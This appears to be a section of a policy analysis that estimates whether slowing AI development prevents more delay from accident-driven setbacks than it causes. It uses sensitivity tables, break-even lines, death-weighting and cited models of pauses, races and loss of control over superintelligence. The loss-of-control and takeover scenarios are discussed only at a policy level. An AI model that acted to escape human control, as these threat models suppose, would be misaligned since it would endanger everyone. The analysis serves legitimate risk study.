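### The estimate

The first worked example used accident probabilities of 50% on the fast path and 25% on the cautious one, and a 60% chance that an accident triggers a setback. Multiplying each accident probability by 60% gives setback probabilities of 30% and 15%, so caution lowers the chance of a setback by 15 percentage points.

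That example also assumed that every setback lasts eight years. Past accidents suggest a wide spread, so suppose that 60% of setbacks last three months, 30% last three years and 10% last 20 years. The mean is

0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.05 years

Only one setback in ten lasts 20 years, but those setbacks account for two thirds of the 3.05-year mean. Caution prevents an expected 0.15 × 3.05 = 0.46 years of delay, or about 5.5 months. It reduces the total expected delay only if it adds less than that, so the one-year slowdown increases the total.

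The expected setback on the fast path is 0.30 × 3.05 years, or 11 months, so a year of caution would cause more delay than it prevented even if better safety work eliminated every accident.

If 40% of setbacks last three months, 30% last three years and 30% last 20 years, the mean setback rises to 7 years and the delay that caution prevents rises to 1.05 years. The same slowdown now prevents more delay than it causes, but by less than three weeks.

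### Changing one input at a time

In the table, each input varies across a plausible range while the others keep their initial values. When the chance of a 20-year setback rises, the chance of a three-month one falls by the same amount.

| Input | Range | Delay that caution prevents | Can it reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in accident probability | 10 to 40 points | 2.2 to 8.8 months | No |
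| Trigger chance | 0.3 to 0.9 | 2.7 to 8.2 months | No |
| Length of the shortest setback | 0 to 1 year | 5.2 to 6.3 months | No |
| Length of the middle setback | 2 to 5 years | 5.0 to 6.6 months | No |
| Length of the longest setback | 10 to 30 years | 3.7 to 7.3 months | No |
| Chance that a setback is the longest kind | 0 to 30% | 1.9 to 12.6 months | Yes, above 28% |
| Caution delay | 3 to 18 months | 5.5 months | Yes, below 5.5 months |

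Only two inputs can reverse the decision on their own: the share of setbacks that last for decades and the length of the caution delay. The delay could be far shorter than the slowdown, as in the earlier example where developers who paused for a year ended up only three months behind schedule. If that happened here, the slowdown would be worthwhile even with the lower chance of a 20-year setback.

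### Changing two inputs together

Testing inputs one at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. The next table shows how many months of delay caution prevents for different combinations of two inputs, caution's effect on the probability of a setback and the share of setbacks that last 20 years.

| Reduction in setback probability | No 20-year setbacks | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
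| 5 points | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 10 points | 1.3 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 15 points | 1.9 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 12.6 |
| 25 points | 3.2 | 9.2 | 15.1 | 21.0 |

Raising the reduction from 15 points to 25 gives about nine months, as does raising the share of 20-year setbacks from 10% to 20%. Neither change alone justifies a year's delay, but both together do, because they give 15 months.

Such combinations matter more if the inputs tend to be correlated. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes accidents, public backlash, regulation and deliberate slowdown as a system in which each can affect the others. For instance, a country that is more willing than most to impose new restrictions after an accident may also keep them for longer.

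An analyst should build a few complete scenarios and average their results, because averaging each input first can give the wrong answer. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the calm one, caution lowers the setback probability by 5 points and no setback lasts 20 years. In the tense one, it lowers the probability by 25 points and 20% of setbacks last 20 years. Averaging the inputs gives the original 15 points and 10%, which imply that caution prevents 5.5 months of delay. But it prevents 0.6 months in the calm world and 15.1 in the tense one, an average of 7.9. If the 20-year setbacks occurred in the calm world instead, the average would be only 3.1 months.

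### The break-even line

The 5.5-month figure is useful only to someone who accepts every input. A range with its break-even line lets people with different beliefs use the same calculation. To break even, caution must lower the setback probability by the caution delay divided by the mean setback:

| Delay caused by caution | Reduction needed if the mean setback is 3.05 years | Reduction needed if it is 7 years |
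|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 4 points | 2 points |
| Six months | 16 points | 7 points |
| One year | 33 points | 14 points |
| Two years | 66 points | 29 points |

If the fast path has a 30% chance of a setback, caution can lower that chance by at most 30 percentage points. On average, a two-year delay would therefore lose more time than it saves with the shorter mean setback, and with the longer one it would save time only if caution prevented nearly every setback. A six-week delay needs only a small reduction in the chance of a setback to save time. Two people who disagree about nuclear power's relevance to AI could still agree to reject the two-year delay and accept the six-week one, provided they thought six weeks of work would lower the chance of a setback by four points.

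The line also shows how much delay a wrong decision would add. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing AI risk, discusses what happens if a regulator delays the technology after greatly overestimating the probability or severity of a catastrophe. A regulator could also misjudge setbacks. Suppose an official approves the one-year slowdown because she thinks 30% of setbacks last 20 years, when the true figure is 10%. Her mistake adds an expected 6.5 months of delay. If she rejects the slowdown and the true figure is 30%, her mistake adds only about 18 days.

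If a six-month delay achieved the same 15-point reduction, the larger mistake would instead be wrongly rejecting it, which would lose six and a half months, compared with about two weeks for wrongly approving it. An official who cannot tell which figure is right therefore has a good reason to accept a six-month delay and refuse a one-year delay.

### Evidence worth collecting

The most useful evidence would show how often a backlash lasts for decades. Even if 30% of setbacks lasted 20 years, a quarter of samples of a dozen cases would contain two or fewer such setbacks. An analyst might see the same result if the true share were 10%. A sample of fifty cases would contain about 15 long setbacks at the higher rate and five at the lower one, so the two rates would be hard to confuse.

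Evidence about the delay from caution is probably easier to get. A company that pauses training could publish its original schedule in advance, then report how late its next models and their medical uses were. Short pauses would reveal little about a halt lasting several years, but they could show whether a year's slowdown is likely to delay the benefits by 12 months or only three.

It is much harder to measure how far safety work lowers the chance of an accident. Gan uses a model of loss of control to show how useful even a rough measurement would be. In the model, a regulator promises that the monthly hazard will stay below about 5% and that no AI milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. No rule can guarantee both unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

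At 69%, one plan works. The developer spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats its usual development path using the accumulated computing power. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, the smallest loss under a plan of this kind would be 4.1%. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results do not show whether any plan would work. The percentages depend on an illustrative scenario, but they give a regulator a measurement to aim for.

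An official can also start with a short slowdown and use test results to decide whether to extend it. Bostrom models this approach for superintelligence. In his model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and its developers test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The tests rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but very dangerous systems fail them repeatedly. The best policy is to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly, which isn't possible with a launch date fixed in advance. This approach fails if the people in charge ignore the results.

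### Deaths in the accident itself

So far the estimate counts only delay, not the direct harm from a serious accident. Suppose that an accident kills 10,000 people and that AI would save a million lives a year. The deaths then equal the number of lives AI would save in a hundredth of a year, or about 3.7 days. Caution lowers the probability of an accident by 25 percentage points, so including these deaths adds the equivalent of less than a day to the 5.5 months of delay that caution prevents.

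The setback does far more harm than the accident's 10,000 direct deaths. With a trigger chance of 0.6 and a mean setback of 3.05 years, each accident causes an expected delay of 1.83 years, during which AI would have saved 1.83 million people at a rate of one million a year. In this count, the setback outweighs the direct harm by more when AI's expected benefits are larger. If AI would save ten million lives a year, the 10,000 deaths equal about nine hours of benefits, while the expected delay is still 1.83 years.

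Taken literally, the estimate implies that a company would seem to do a great deal of good by concealing its responsibility for an accident and so preventing a backlash. An accident that killed 10,000 people and caused no backlash would count as a loss of less than four days. Concealment would keep other developers from learning what went wrong, and the next accident could be worse, but most people would object to it even if it had no such effect.

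The moral objection is that it's wrong to offset people killed in an accident against strangers who might be saved later. The victims are identifiable people, and curing someone else doesn't bring them back to their families. A company that releases a dangerous system also causes deaths, whereas a regulator who delays a cure fails to prevent deaths from disease. Many people think that difference matters morally, and the law often treats the two differently.

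The objection is weaker before an accident than after it. When officials choose a path, nobody knows who will die either way, and a patient's death the year before a cure arrives is as real a loss as a death caused by a faulty machine. Someone who still thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one can give accident deaths extra weight. If each counted as ten deaths from disease, the 10,000 accident deaths would equal about five weeks of benefits. The weight would have to be about 180 for them to matter as much as the expected setback. Someone who thinks no number of later cures could justify the deaths should leave them out of this calculation.

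### Losing the benefits for good

At a 3% discount rate, as calculated earlier, losing AI's benefits forever counts as a delay of about 33 years. Each percentage point of that risk therefore adds about four months of expected delay. If every other delay is discounted at the same rate, the one-year slowdown breaks even when it also lowers the chance of permanent loss by about 1.8 points.

Estimates of how far caution could lower that chance vary enormously. Gan's model takes its 75% probability of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. That paper gives an example in which risk limits enforced by outside assessors cut the probability to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. At four months of delay per percentage point, the 35-point reduction would justify a delay of almost 12 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasters gave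 a 0.47% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. Even if every such catastrophe were permanent and caution halved the risk, the reduction would justify only about four more weeks of delay.

In the same example, the AI Futures Project suggests limiting each company to roughly a 1% existential risk per month. By this count, one company operating at the limit for a month would cause an expected loss equal to four months of delay. The project acknowledges that this limit is high. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

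But extinction is much worse than a long delay. The 33 years measure only what AI would have added, so they suit a world that bans AI forever and otherwise carries on, but they leave out the deaths in an extinction. Counted the same way as accident victims, at a million lives a year, the deaths of all eight billion people would equal 8,000 years of benefits. Each percentage point of extinction risk would then equal 80 years of delay instead of four months.

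Neither figure includes people who have not been born. Haggstrom criticises Bostrom's timing model for leaving them out, since many people care about what happens after their own deaths. But he is also uneasy about the opposite extreme, citing Bostrom's earlier claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. If each year of delay meant a million deaths, that reduction would justify a century of delay. That reasoning would make the interests of everybody alive today almost irrelevant, which many people find as hard to accept as ignoring future generations.

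The 33-year figure also depends on discounting lives, which many people reject. Bostrom limits discounting to *pure time preference*, meaning that people care less about later years. His model already includes the chance that they die before the benefits arrive, so a discount for that would count the same risk twice. In his model, discounting makes the best launch date later if superintelligence only lengthens life, but earlier if it also makes life much better.

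Consent is a separate objection. Haggstrom thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he doubts that ordinary people would trade even a small risk of extinction for a much longer life. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a halt, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll found similar support. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds instead that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though it calls any such estimate very speculative. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is a reason not to leave the choice to a few executives.

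### Who waits

An average delay can hide large differences between patients. Suppose that a cure would arrive in five years on the fast path and six on the cautious one, if there is no setback. With the original setback lengths, the chance that a patient lives to receive it depends on how long she has left:

| Years the patient has left without the cure | Fast path | Cautious path |
|---|---|---|
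| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5.5 | 88% | 0% |
| 7 | 88% | 94% |
| 12 | 97% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

The first patient dies before either path can help her. Nearly all the harm from caution falls on the second, who would probably have lived if nobody had slowed down. The patient with seven years left has a somewhat better chance with caution, because it makes a setback less likely. The pattern is not perfectly regular, since a patient with eight and a half years left does slightly better on the fast path. A person with 50 years left receives the cure either way, though perhaps after a long illness.

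Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that people there still have fewer years left to live on average. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore move faster than one that weighs everyone's interests equally. The conclusion changes if living well past 70 adds little to a person's life, since the young would then have far more to lose than the old.

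Bostrom rejects that view, partly because of what old people say. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health, over two thirds would part with no more than a month. But an old patient may care more about a grandchild's safety than her own cure. The fairest slowdown would probably exempt medical tools that add little risk, so that fewer people in the second patient's position had to wait.

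### A rival that does not slow down

The estimate assumes that caution applies to everyone whose accidents could cause a setback. Suppose that the United States slows down but China does not, and that only half of the expected 15-point reduction in risk happens because Chinese developers still have accidents. American caution then prevents only 2.7 months of delay. It may also cause less delay if patients can get the same treatments from China.

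The AI Futures Project points out that American restraint would also slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that current safety demands would affect the race by only 1% or 2%, and adds that most people who want a full pause want both countries to join it. These are fair arguments for modest rules, but a slowdown long enough to delay the benefits by a year is a much larger demand.

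Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to study when pausing would serve a state's own interests. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Whether the two states pause or race depends on how bad each thinks a catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, and how uncertain the technology is. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear losing more. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other, or the leader may pause while the state behind it races to overtake.

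The catastrophe they consider is a loss of control over superintelligence, which would ruin both states. By the same reasoning, a government that fears only a recoverable accident has much less reason to risk losing the race. The prospect of a three-year setback might lead companies to coordinate at home but not be enough for Washington or Beijing to slow down.

An agreement between countries to pause might also not last. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumes development can catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted. The country behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. Deterring secret development therefore requires ever closer monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or after 32 if monitoring costs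 half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never have enough reason to agree. A one-year pause fits within the 19-month limit, but the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project proposes for the 2030s would need much better terms.

A badly designed pause could also make AI development more secretive. Bostrom warns that countries might cheat by running covert programmes, or that a national security exemption might shift AI from civilian to military uses.

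An estimate in years of delay also can't measure what a country loses when a rival takes the lead. Anthropic argues that the political system in which the most capable AI is built will influence whose interests that AI serves, and that authoritarian governments could use it for repression and military advantage. A cancer drug from a rival's laboratory would work as well as one from an American company, so the estimate would show almost no delay, even if the same rival had gained the power to coerce its neighbours.
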